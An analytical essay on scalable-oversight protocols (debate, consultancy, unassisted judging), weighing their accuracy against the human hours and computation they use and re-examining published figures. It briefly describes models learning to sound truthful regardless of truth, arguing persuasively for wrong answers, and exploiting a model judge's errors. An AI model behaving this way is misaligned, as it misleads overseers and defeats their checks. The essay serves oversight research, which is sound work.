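# Comparing debate, consultancy and unassisted judging at equal cost in human hours and model effort

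## The protocols and what each one consumes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than the people checking it. Researchers test solutions by having a judge answer questions with help from better-informed experts and counting how often the judge is right. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers. In a consultancy, one expert advises the judge and may be wrong. For comparison, the judge also answers alone. These arrangements use very different amounts of human time and computation, so the one with the best score per question may not be the best use of a fixed budget.

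Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards whatever they rated well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Julian Michael asks in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" The difficulty continues after training, because anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

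Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater facing an equally able opponent would do best by telling the truth.

The judge is the person or model that decides which answer is right. An expert is a debater or consultant, human or model, who knows or can see more than the judge. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for who says what to the judge before the judge decides. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In assigned consultancy, one expert argues for an answer chosen at random, so when there are two possible answers, the expert argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, one expert chooses which answer to argue for. In unassisted judging, the judge decides without an expert.

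### The reading test

Most of the experiments with human judges use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote the questions, each with four possible answers.

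Two groups of people then checked every question. In the first, five people read the question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 more seconds to answer. In the second, three or five people read the text with no time limit, answered the question, and rated whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was the best distractor. If most of the timed readers got a sound question wrong, it went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

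One HARD question asks how a character called Sara feels about a Chevrolet ad. The right answer is that she is sorry she did not watch the whole ad before reacting to it. One wrong answer is that the ad's glorification of the military upsets her. A reader with 40 seconds might search for "Chevrolet", find an angry first reaction and stop there.

The debate experiments filtered the questions further. Michael and colleagues kept only HARD questions on Gutenberg stories that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and dropped those that a sentence or two of the story could settle, since a debater could win with one quotation. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also required every unhurried reader to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and for the human trials they removed by hand any question with an option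 like "all of the above". Both teams cut the four options to two, which raises the accuracy of random guessing to 50%, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used two options but picked the wrong one at random, which presumably makes the questions easier.

Human judges also use up stories, because hearing an argument about a story teaches a judge something about it. Khan and colleagues therefore never asked their human judges a second question about the same story. After all filtering, they had 200 usable questions for human judges.

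### Hiding the source or showing it

The source is the text or data that settles the question, here the story. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the experts can read the source but the judge cannot. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the experts' arguments and any short passages they quote. Software marks the quotations that match the story word for word, so the judge can trust their wording without trusting the expert who chose them. Fiction helps because nobody can answer questions about Sara from general knowledge.

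Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial way to make one of two equally clever people the expert. It stands in for cases where the source is too large or too technical for the judge to use. It also rules out the obvious low-effort alternative of giving the judge the story. Whether the judge has the story greatly affects how much time judging takes, because "unassisted" can mean either a near-guess made in seconds without the story or a careful answer after a long read.

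Some settings fall in between. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the text write one argument for each answer, then gave the arguments to judges who had not read the full text. According to Michael and colleagues, the judges could look at the text for 90 seconds.

Other tasks hide no information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a weaker model the full programming problem or logic puzzle along with a stronger model's proposed answer, so the judge lacked ability rather than information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses scientific topics that few members of the public know, such as mirror life. More time may or may not help a judge on these tasks, but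 when the judge can't see the story, extra time alone cannot supply the missing facts.

### One question through each protocol

Suppose the checkers had picked the military answer as the best distractor for the question about Sara, and the question then went to a debate under the rules of Michael and colleagues, with humans in every role.

Two debaters read the whole story, which averages 27,700 characters in their sample. The judge reads the question and both answers, then writes down a probability for each and any first thoughts. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, up to 750 characters each, of which at most 250 can be quotation, while the judge waits for the slower of the two. The debater with the wrong answer often takes longer, so the software holds back both statements until both are in, to keep the delay from revealing which answer is wrong. After that, they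 take turns. The judge comments or asks something, debater A replies while B waits, then B replies while A waits, and the judge waits through both replies.

The judge decides when to stop. The rules put a small price on continuing, through the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A calculation shows how small the price is. A judge whose stated confidence is accurate expects a score of about −0.47 when stopping at 90% and about −0.40 at 92%. Two extra points of confidence are therefore worth one more round. The score only moves the judge up or down a leaderboard, though. Pay was hourly, and 0.05 is a nudge against dawdling, not a measurement of what a round costs.

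Under assigned consultancy, one person reads the story and a coin flip decides which answer they defend, so half the time the consultant must persuade the judge that Sara is upset about the military. The consultant gets 1,500 characters a round and 500 of quotation, double a debater's allowance, so the judge reads at most as much per round as in a debate. The judge waits for one writer instead of two, but has to find what the consultant left out without an opponent to point it out. Michael and colleagues chose the coin flip to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback and to keep the starting odds at 50/50, as in debate.

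In their model-judged tests, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both run each consultancy twice, once for each answer, and average the results. The second run is part of the experiment and should not count toward what the protocol consumes, since someone using consultancy to get an answer would run it once.

Open consultancy has the same participants, but the consultant reads the story and picks a side. This is closer to asking a real adviser. Elasky and colleagues consider it the cleaner baseline because nobody has to argue for something they think is false, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) also bases its experiments on it. Letting the consultant choose also changes how accurate a judge can be while spending almost no time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time under assigned consultancy, but as often as the consultant is under open consultancy.

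In open consultancy, the model does not always choose its answer live. Kenton and colleagues made their open consultancies by selecting the assigned ones in which the model had defended the answer it would have given anyway.

Debate also has open versions. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater picks an answer and the other is assigned the remaining one. In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debate, one model proposes an answer and the other may agree with it, so there may be no dispute to judge. Elasky and colleagues also tried a double consultancy, which adds a second independent consultant to match the amount of answer-writing that models do in debate.

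Unassisted judging takes only as long as reading one question and two answers when the source is hidden, but when the source is visible, the judge also reads the story. In Pang and colleagues' unhurried checks, people spent about 50 to 60 minutes reading one story, answering its twenty questions and giving the accompanying ratings. They read the story once for all the questions, which reduces the reading time per question. Michael and colleagues saved their experts' time in the same way, usually having two or three people read a given story and then argue several questions about it.

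| Protocol | Who reads the story | Who writes | Who waits | What models generate if they replace the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both debaters | Both debaters, and the judge if interactive | The judge during speeches, debaters during other people's turns | Speeches for both answers |
| Assigned consultancy | The consultant | The consultant and whoever asks the questions | The judge and consultant in alternation | Longer speeches for one answer |
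| Open consultancy | The consultant | The consultant and whoever asks the questions | The judge and consultant in alternation | A choice of answer, then speeches for it |
| Unassisted, source hidden | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Unassisted, source visible | The judge | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

A model generates much more text than the judge reads. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per speech and consultants to 300, over three rounds, so a judge had at most 900 words of argument to read under either protocol. The model wrote private notes before each speech. In the main human trial, it also wrote sixteen drafts of each speech, and the judge saw only the one that another model selected as most persuasive.

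### Static and interactive protocols

In a static protocol the judge reads a finished transcript and decides, while in an interactive one the judge also questions the experts between rounds. Khan and colleagues ran both kinds with human judges. Static debate needs no questioner, since the debaters can argue with each other. Consultancy depends on questions, so in the static version GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant beforehand and the human judge read the exchange afterwards. This saves human time but adds some computation.

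Judges have to wait again when the protocol is interactive. Their system took 30 to 60 seconds to generate each new round. Over three rounds the judge waits twice, for a calculated one to two minutes per question, not counting the time spent thinking of what to ask. Human experts take longer, and Michael and colleagues let participants log in whenever they liked, with set hours each week to keep the debates moving.

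A static transcript has a known length, so an experimenter can control how long people spend on it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added only one round of counter-arguments to their earlier format. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) starts a countdown, set at 600 words per minute, whenever the judge opens a turn. The minimum viewing time is about 61 seconds for the shortest debate and 83 for the longest. Because 600 words per minute is very fast, a conscientious judge will take longer.

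Several judges can also read the same static transcript, which reduces the expert labour needed per judge. An interactive transcript follows one judge's questions and may be of little use to another. Khan and colleagues generated a fresh transcript for every judge, even in the static protocols, so they did not make this saving.

### Accuracy per question and correct answers per day

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one judge works an eight-hour day and has more questions than anyone could finish. A debate takes 24 minutes of the judge's time, and the judge is right in 90% of debates. A consultancy takes 12 minutes, and the judge is right in 75% of them. In a day, the judge can settle 20 questions by debate and get 18 right, or settle 40 by consultancy and get 30 right.

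Debate is 15 percentage points more accurate per question than consultancy but produces 12 fewer correct answers per day. Consultancy also produces ten wrong answers per day, compared with two from debate, which may matter more to someone who has to act on the answers. The 480 minutes include only the judge's time. The 20 debates also required two debaters, and the 40 consultancies required one consultant.

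## Deciding whose hours count

An evaluator has to decide whose time to count before timing anything. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the debate from the earlier example takes 24 minutes of the judge's time and 30 minutes of each debater's. The judge could instead read the story, which takes 45 minutes per question and gives the same 90% accuracy. Debate takes a little over half as long as reading if only the judge's time counts, but nearly twice as long if everyone's does, because the total is then 84 minutes.

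### Three accounts

Let J be the judge-hours per question and E the total hours per question for all human experts. Let w_J and w_E be the hourly pay of judges and experts, and M the price of the computation.

- Full-labour account: cost = J + E
- Judge-time account: cost = J
- Money account: cost = w_J × J + w_E × E + M

The full-labour account suits someone running a human labelling project, who has to recruit the debaters as well as the judge. Those debaters could be doing other work. For example, a team that puts three people on each debate could instead have all three read the story and vote.

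The judge-time account suits someone forecasting how much human time oversight will take once AI systems do the arguing. It leaves out the experts' hours because that setup will have no human experts.

The money account suits someone buying labels today, who can hire people, pay for model calls or mix the two. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formal version for companies deploying AI agents. They define operating cost as the cost of running the agent plus the cost of human oversight, and choose the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. They tested this on 16 agent systems auditing patient records. Two of the systems were about equally accurate working alone, with GPT-5.4 right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews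 per thousand cases.

Neither of the accounts measured in hours includes computation. Having a model write sixteen drafts of every speech instead of one adds nothing to either total, so anyone using these accounts should also report model effort.

### Human debaters as stand-ins for future AI

There is a decent argument for not counting human debaters' hours. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly from a university debate team because they wanted the strongest debaters available, to serve as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". On this view, the debaters' hours are needed only for the experiment. Anyone who later uses debate to oversee an AI system will rely on computation instead, and the scarce input will be people who can judge.

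Replacing human debaters with a model changes judges' accuracy as well as the number of human hours. When the same team used GPT-4 as the expert, accuracy fell from 84% to 78% in debate and rose from 74% to 80% in consultancy, so debate no longer had the lead. Debates also grew from an average of 2.7 rounds to 3.8, which probably changed the judge-hours too. Debate lost its lead partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong one, compared with 60% when the dishonest consultant was human.

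Nobody has observed "84% accuracy with free debaters" in that experiment. The figure combines the accuracy achieved with one set of debaters with the hours or model effort of another. An evaluator should take the accuracy, the judges' hours and the experts' hours or model effort from the same run. Khan and colleagues' later trial allows this, since its human judges reached 88% accuracy with model debaters, and the effort those same models used can be reported alongside that accuracy.

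A defender of the free-debater view can answer that 84% is a forecast for a model that argues as well as a good student debater. That is a reasonable use of the number if the condition is stated with it, but the model would have to match the students at defending false answers as well as true ones. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed useful evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. They expect more skilled debaters to miss less evidence, but concede that dishonest debaters would improve too.

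If only the judges' hours count, an experimenter can raise accuracy by giving the expert debaters a week to prepare each speech. A comparison on this basis therefore needs to limit the experts' effort to a level that a model could plausibly match.

### One-off costs

Model debaters may be cheap per question and still expensive to create. Before the first debate, someone may have to train the models, build the software and teach the judges. Let F be everything spent once, v the cost of each further question, and N the number of questions the investment serves before someone has to make it again. Then

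cost per question = v + F/N

Suppose protocol A has the higher one-off cost and the lower running cost. It becomes cheaper than protocol B once N passes

N* = (F_A − F_B) / (v_B − v_A)

In an invented example, the judge earns $20 an hour. Reading the story costs $15 per question, plus a one-time $1,000 to train the judges. A debate between specially trained models costs $8 in judge time and $2 in computation per question, plus a one-time $41,000 for the debaters, the judges and the platform. Judges are right 90% of the time either way.

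| Questions served (N) | Judge reads the story | Debate between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $16.00 | $51.00 |
| 8,000 | $15.13 | $15.13 |
| 80,000 | $15.01 | $10.51 |

Reading wins easily on small projects, but debate overtakes it at 8,000 questions. N should count only the questions settled before the one-off investments have to be repeated, because judges leave and newer models make the trained debaters obsolete. If both investments have to be repeated every year and the project settles 5,000 questions a year, debate never catches up in this example, however long the project runs.

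The cost of training human judges varies widely. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), which had crowdworkers mark up documents, paid each worker $4 to watch a 20-minute training video and also paid for trial rounds. Fifteen people began the training and eleven completed it, so the project started training about 1.36 people for each one it could use.

Annotators for a database of terrorist attacks need far more training. According to *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), they attend about 8 hours of presentations, then complete a further stage estimated to take 25 to 40 hours. That makes 33 to 48 hours per person if the two don't overlap. This training adds 40 to 58 minutes per question if it is spread over 50 questions, which is more than the judge spends on the invented debate. It adds two or three minutes per question if it is spread over 1,000.

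Not all early work belongs in F. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their pilots to final results. If one person had worked on this full-time for 2,000 hours (an assumption, since they give no total), each of their 413 debates and consultancies would carry 4.8 hours of set-up. But they spent part of that year working out rules, such as how long a speech should be, that the next team can copy. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, make the same distinction in a study of models that classify sentiment in news articles. They used 139 GPU-hours on 180 training runs to compare ways of collecting data, and they point out that this is the computation used for the research, not the amount needed to deploy one system.

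Splitting set-up time between protocols also takes care. Michael and colleagues began holding regular feedback sessions when their participants already had plenty of practice at human debate, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and model debaters. Splitting those sessions equally would assign too many hours to human debate, although its own earlier practice took months. A platform that serves both protocols adds the same number of hours to each, which leaves the difference in hours unchanged but moves the ratio closer to one. Anyone who writes that debate takes twice as many hours as consultancy should say whether that figure includes shared set-up time.

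### When human judgments train a model judge

So far each human verdict has settled one question. Elasky and colleagues instead treat debate as a way to produce reward labels, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. Michael and colleagues suggest collecting human verdicts on debates, training a model judge on them, and using that judge to score the debates that model debaters learn from. The human hours are then spent only once. If people give B verdicts and the model judge makes K decisions, each decision uses J × B/K judge-hours.

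Using human verdicts to train a model judge favours the slower, more accurate protocol. In the earlier example, debate took 12 minutes more of the judge's time than consultancy and was 15 percentage points more accurate. If each verdict supports 100 decisions by the model judge, the extra time comes to about 7 seconds per decision. Assuming the model judge ends up about as accurate as the labels it learned from, the accuracy gap doesn't shrink, and the model can repeat a mistake learned from bad labels thousands of times.

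Reuse also makes it matter less whose hours are counted. The debate took 84 minutes of human time in total, or 50 seconds per decision when spread over 100 decisions. The judge's time alone comes to 14 seconds per decision. Reuse therefore reduces the difference between the two counts from an hour per question to 36 seconds per decision.

Chatterjee and colleagues work through a scenario of this kind with assumed prices. Guidelines, training, supervision, 10,000 human labels and model training cost just under €20,000 in total. That is €2.00 per decision if the resulting classifier makes 10,000 decisions, and €0.02 if it makes a million. Running the classifier adds less than a hundredth of a cent per decision. They also note that frequent retraining shortens the useful life of a label. This especially affects a judge used to train debaters, because the debaters learn to exploit its mistakes.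 Michael and colleagues therefore want people to keep supplying new verdicts as the debaters improve, so K can't grow indefinitely while B stays fixed.

Sometimes the aim is to estimate a rate, such as how often a system is right, and not to settle each question. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a condition for when a model judge, checked against some human labels, does this more cheaply than human labels alone. With c_H the price of a human label, c_L the price of a model decision and θ the rate in question, the model judge is cheaper when

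(√A + √(D × c_L/c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

Here A reflects the uncertainty from calibrating the model judge on a limited number of human labels, and D reflects the uncertainty from running it on a limited number of items. The formula leaves out some of the effort, including the model's decisions on the calibration items.

For a system that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.16. If A is 0.09, D is 0.16 and a model decision costs a hundredth as much as a human label, the left-hand side is about 0.116, and the calculated saving from using the model judge is 28%. If A is 0.16 or more, the model judge saves nothing even when its decisions are free, because it needs so much human checking that the evaluator may as well use the human labels directly.

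### A lawyer's hour and a crowdworker's hour

Adding up person-hours treats everyone's hour as equal, though wages differ widely. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents written by a model. Forty of them came through the data company Snorkel AI, which typically paid $100 to $150 an hour. The crowdworkers in *Controlled Text Reduction* earned $2 for a task that took ten minutes on average, or $12 an hour. If hours are weighted by wage, an hour from one of the Snorkel lawyers counts as roughly 8 to 12 crowdworker hours.

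The weight given to a legal expert's hour depends a lot on where the expert lives. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour and undergraduates $7. At $15, the weight of an expert's hour drops to about 1.25 crowdworker hours, though nothing suggests the work is worse.

A single project can put several prices on the same kind of hour. The other eleven lawyers in JudgmentBench came from two large firms and took part pro bono, so their time cost nothing in cash. Yang and colleagues valued it at $1,000 an hour and the Snorkel lawyers' time at $125, which gave $48,500 for 242 hours and 15 minutes of work. They say this is an imputed value, not money spent. The total implies that the firm lawyers contributed about 21 hours, or 9% of the time and 43% of the value. At $125 an hour for everyone, the work would be worth about $30,300,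 and at $1,000 about $242,000.

Greater seniority did not mean greater accuracy in that study either. When choosing between two documents, one designed to be better, lawyers with 20 or more years of experience picked the better one 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. This gap may overstate the junior lawyers' skill, because the better document was nearly always the longer one and the senior lawyers may have been less swayed by length. Either way, a judge's skill should be counted under accuracy. If expensive judges are right more often, their accuracy scores will already reflect it, and discounting their hours as well would count the skill twice.

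The alternative is to weight hours by scarcity, meaning by how much more the project could do with one extra hour. In the invented example, the judge has time for 20 debates a day, and each debate takes one hour of debaters' time in total. If the debaters have only ten hours between them, the project manages ten debates and the judge is idle for half the day. An extra debater-hour would then add one debate, or 0.9 of a correct answer, while an extra judge-hour would add nothing. If the debaters have 40 hours instead, at the same rates of pay, an extra judge-hour would add 2.25 correct answers and an extra debater-hour would add nothing.

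Wages are the better weights for hours if a buyer can hire as many as needed at the going rate. A team with a fixed set of people should instead weight hours by how scarce each kind of person's time is. Treating debaters' time as free is an extreme scarcity weighting, which assumes that good arguments will be plentiful while good judges are scarce.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), having three people rate each of 100 recorded conversations with a voice assistant takes about 35 person-hours a week, while two model judges do the job for a few dollars. The team cares less about the saving than about how rater time limits the number of conversations it can check. With models doing most of the rating and people making spot checks, the team thinks it could check 1,000 a week without hiring more raters. Engineers' attention then becomes the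 scarce resource, so the weights have to change again.

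## Measuring the judge's time

All three accounts include J, the judge-hours per question. J is awkward to measure, because a judge with a debate open on the screen may be reading it, typing a question, waiting for a debater or making lunch. An experimenter who wants a usable figure has to time the activities separately:

J = t_read + t_ask + t_wait + t_decide + t_explain

| Part | Start the clock when | Stop the clock when | Main difficulty |
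|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | New text appears | The judge starts typing or opens the answer screen | The judge may be away |
| Asking | The judge starts typing a question | The judge sends it | Thinking up the question looks like reading |
| Waiting | The judge sends the question | The next speech appears | The judge may be doing other work |
| Deciding | The judge opens the answer screen | The judge locks in an answer | Judges form opinions while they read |
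| Explaining | The judge has locked in the answer | The judge submits the explanation | Some interfaces collect both together |

Software can time typing and waiting accurately, but reading and deciding overlap, so it seems better to report them as one figure. Hiding the answer buttons until the judge clicks to confirm having finished reading would not separate the two, because the click would only record when the judge felt ready to answer.

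The time judges spend writing explanations should be recorded separately, because explanations often serve the experiment more than the protocol. Khan and colleagues required a written reason with every answer and used these reasons to screen judges and to work out why judges went wrong. Someone using debate only to settle questions might drop the requirement. But having to justify an answer may also make judges more careful, so an evaluator who subtracts the writing time should not assume that accuracy would stay the same without the requirement.

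Including the time judges spend on forms after the verdict can also bias a comparison. Michael and colleagues had everyone fill in a feedback form after each session. Six items on the judge's form asked for a rating of each expert, so judges gave twelve ratings after a debate and six after a consultancy. If the timing ran until the judge submitted the form, the six extra ratings would make debate look slower than it is.

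### Idle time and interrupted sessions

To exclude idle time, a study can stop the clock after a set period without a keystroke or mouse movement. This cut-off should be longer than a slow reader needs for the longest text on one screen, because people also sit still when they read. Under Khan and colleagues' final rules, a static transcript held up to 900 words of argument, which takes 3 minutes 45 seconds to read at an assumed 240 words per minute. A one-minute cut-off would exclude most of that reading time unless the judge happened to scroll. Publishing the totals under a second cut-off as well would show how much they depend on the cut-off chosen.

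Some interruptions last for days. One judge in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who was deciding why a spy in a story had sold weapons to some Cubans, complained that one debater's evidence had not mentioned weapons. In the next turn the judge wrote "not sure where I was mentally last week" and conceded that both debaters had mentioned them. The debate ran into a second week, though the judge probably worked on it for minutes. Some of that time presumably went on rereading, which a single sitting would have avoided.

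An invented session shows how much the possible figures for a judge's time can differ. A judge opens a debate at 10:00 on Monday, spends 1 minute on the question and logs off. The judge returns at 15:00 on Tuesday and spends 3 minutes reading the opening statements and 2 minutes typing a question. The debaters take 20 minutes to reply, and the judge answers email in the meantime with the debate still open. The judge then spends 3 minutes reading the replies, 1 minute deciding and 2 minutes writing an explanation.

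The debate took 29 hours and 31 minutes from start to finish. The judge had it open for 32 minutes and worked on it for 12 minutes, or 10 without the explanation. The 20-minute wait counts toward J if the judge has to sit through it, as in a scheduled session, but mostly doesn't if the judge can do something else. The experimenter should therefore report which applied.

A time limit distorts the log in the other direction, by understating how long a case needs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people checking default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, with and without an AI assistant. The website recorded the time spent on each legal requirement, which is a good level of detail. After 10 minutes, it also saved whatever the participant had entered and marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. A case that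 needed 15 minutes would be logged as taking 10. Researchers who set such a limit should report how many sessions reached it.

The time beginners take is also a poor estimate of how long trained judges would need under the same protocol. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, but the researchers allowed 10 because their participants were new to the work.

### Were debates really 68% as long?

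Michael and colleagues say that debate was more accurate and more efficient than consultancy, with debates "68% of the length" of consultancies. This figure deserves a close look because theirs was the first experiment to show debate helping human judges on a realistic task.

The 19 participants were all employees of New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, and six belonged to the research team. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, serving as both experts and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

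| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Expert characters per round | Expert characters per session (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | 3,560 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | 4,020 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | 4,510 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | 3,890 |

The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so after adjusting for differences in skill between judges (p = 0.049). Judges probably could not have reached 100% accuracy, because the debaters considered some of the official answers doubtful or wrong. The team estimates a practical ceiling of about 92.5%. The two AI settings did not differ significantly from each other or from either human setting.

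The 68% is the ratio of rounds, 2.7 for debate to 4.0 for consultancy. But a round of human debate contained more text than a round of human consultancy. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so debates had about 89% as much text.

The 89% is calculated from averages, so it could be off if long sessions tended to have unusually short or long rounds. But the same method reproduces the team's figure that debates needed 61% as much evidence from the story. Human debaters quoted 362 new characters per round and consultants 402, which comes to 977 and 1,608 per session. The team apparently measured evidence in characters and length in rounds. Most readers will take "68% as long" to refer to the amount of text, and on that reading the claim overstates debate's advantage.

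When GPT-4 was the expert, debates took fewer rounds than consultancies but, by the same calculation, contained 16% more text. Which protocol was longer therefore depends on whether length is measured in rounds or text.

The released data could replace the 89% with an exact figure. New York University hosts *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, and Khan and colleagues have used the human debates from this experiment to fine-tune models. Adding up the characters in each human session would settle the question of text length. The judge's minutes would be much harder to work out, even with a timestamp on every turn, because it is hard to tell from a six-day gap between turns how long the judge worked.

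Any comparison of minutes would also need to account for when the sessions took place. The team introduced consultancy in June and AI experts in July, when many participants had already judged human debates for months. The mix of participants also changed, and some worked much faster than others. A fair comparison would compare each judge's time on debates with the same judge's time on consultancies.

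### Judges who stop early

A judge who stops after one round saves time but may get the answer wrong. Judges were 84% accurate, so they got about 24 of the 154 human debates wrong. In a quarter of those, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. These two groups total about eight debates.

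Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. If that had corrected the verdicts in all eight debates, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, which is a calculated upper limit. But the rule would add more than eight rounds, because it would also prolong every debate that a judge ended early and got right. To estimate the total added, we need the number of early exits among the correct verdicts as well as among the mistakes.

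The judges' score included a small penalty for each extra round, but the team suspects that the penalty did not fully reflect the time and effort another round took. If so, the average of 2.7 rounds partly measures how patient these judges were. More patient judges would presumably have produced longer debates and a different accuracy, so any published time per question should include the stopping rule.

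Hurried reading can do similar damage even in a full-length debate. In 38% of the human debates that were judged incorrectly, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. The corresponding figure for consultancies was 20%.

### Nine minutes per judgment

Khan and colleagues report that annotators spent over 1,000 hours making 6,476 judgments, an average of at least 9.3 minutes each. Khan and colleagues paid them $35 an hour, so each judgment cost about $5.40 in judge time.

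This average combines debates with consultancies and static protocols with interactive ones, so it can't show whether debate took longer than consultancy. It also includes 480 judgments by people who saw only the question and the two answers. If we assume those took one minute each, the others averaged at least 9.9 minutes.

Judgments made during training and screening may raise the average time. The ten experiments that Khan and colleagues list account for 4,314 of the judgments. Training and screening, in which 30 recruits each had 48 questions to answer, could account for up to 1,440 more. New judges are probably slower than experienced ones, so a trained judge may need less time than the average.

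Reading the arguments once probably took less than half of that time. Even 900 words take under four minutes at the assumed reading speed, although some of the earlier experiments had no word limits. Judges must have spent the rest on things like rereading, weighing the arguments, typing questions and writing the explanation. Estimating judge time from word counts alone would miss most of it.

In the interactive protocols, judges waited 30 to 60 seconds for each of two new rounds, which took up 11% to 22% of the 9.3-minute average. They also needed time to write their questions. Yet Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in static and interactive debate. On that evidence, static debate is the better use of a judge's time, at least when the debaters can challenge each other without prompting.

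### Eleven minutes on disputed claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) give separate average times for debate and consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They tested 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The experts were versions of GPT-4o that could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could not look at the scientific articles that settled the claims.

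The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy and recruited 68 judges with opposing beliefs. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge first marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then gave written feedback in each of three rounds of argument before giving a final answer with a written justification.

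Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the arguments to 70.1% afterwards in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate's final lead of 10 points came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were right in 71.1% of debates and 56.0% of consultancies. Sceptical judges were right in 69.0% of debates and 64.3% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

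Sessions averaged about 11 minutes under both protocols. Taken at face value, this means debate scored 10 points higher without taking more of the judge's time, even though each debate round had two speeches and each consultancy round had only one.

The order of the experiment weakens this conclusion. After all the consultancies were finished, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also practised with the interface, which may have made them faster. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy phase, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But careful judges may learn more from an argument, so some of the 10 points could be due to the choice of judges.

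The team also removed abnormally short sessions. This probably excluded people who clicked through without reading, and it raised the average duration. The log should keep such sessions even when the accuracy analysis leaves them out, because a project may have paid for them before discovering the problem.

Rahman and colleagues also give a median of 9.5 minutes for the one-off survey that 650 people completed so that the team could find suitable judges. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the time per judgment. If we treat the median as an average, the survey took about 103 hours in total, or roughly 7 minutes for each of the 896 sessions in the final data.

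Recording each judge's answer before the arguments begin takes little effort and makes it possible to measure what the later minutes added. Rahman and colleagues' consultancies took 11 minutes each and left judges slightly less accurate than when they started. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the same before-and-after comparison and finds that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Judges who began with less confidence gained more in that study, so the time may be better spent on people who are still unsure.

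### Why rounds, words and minutes don't convert

Each round lets the judge ask another question and adds another wait, and each word adds to the reading. The ratio between two protocols' lengths can therefore be different in rounds, words and minutes.

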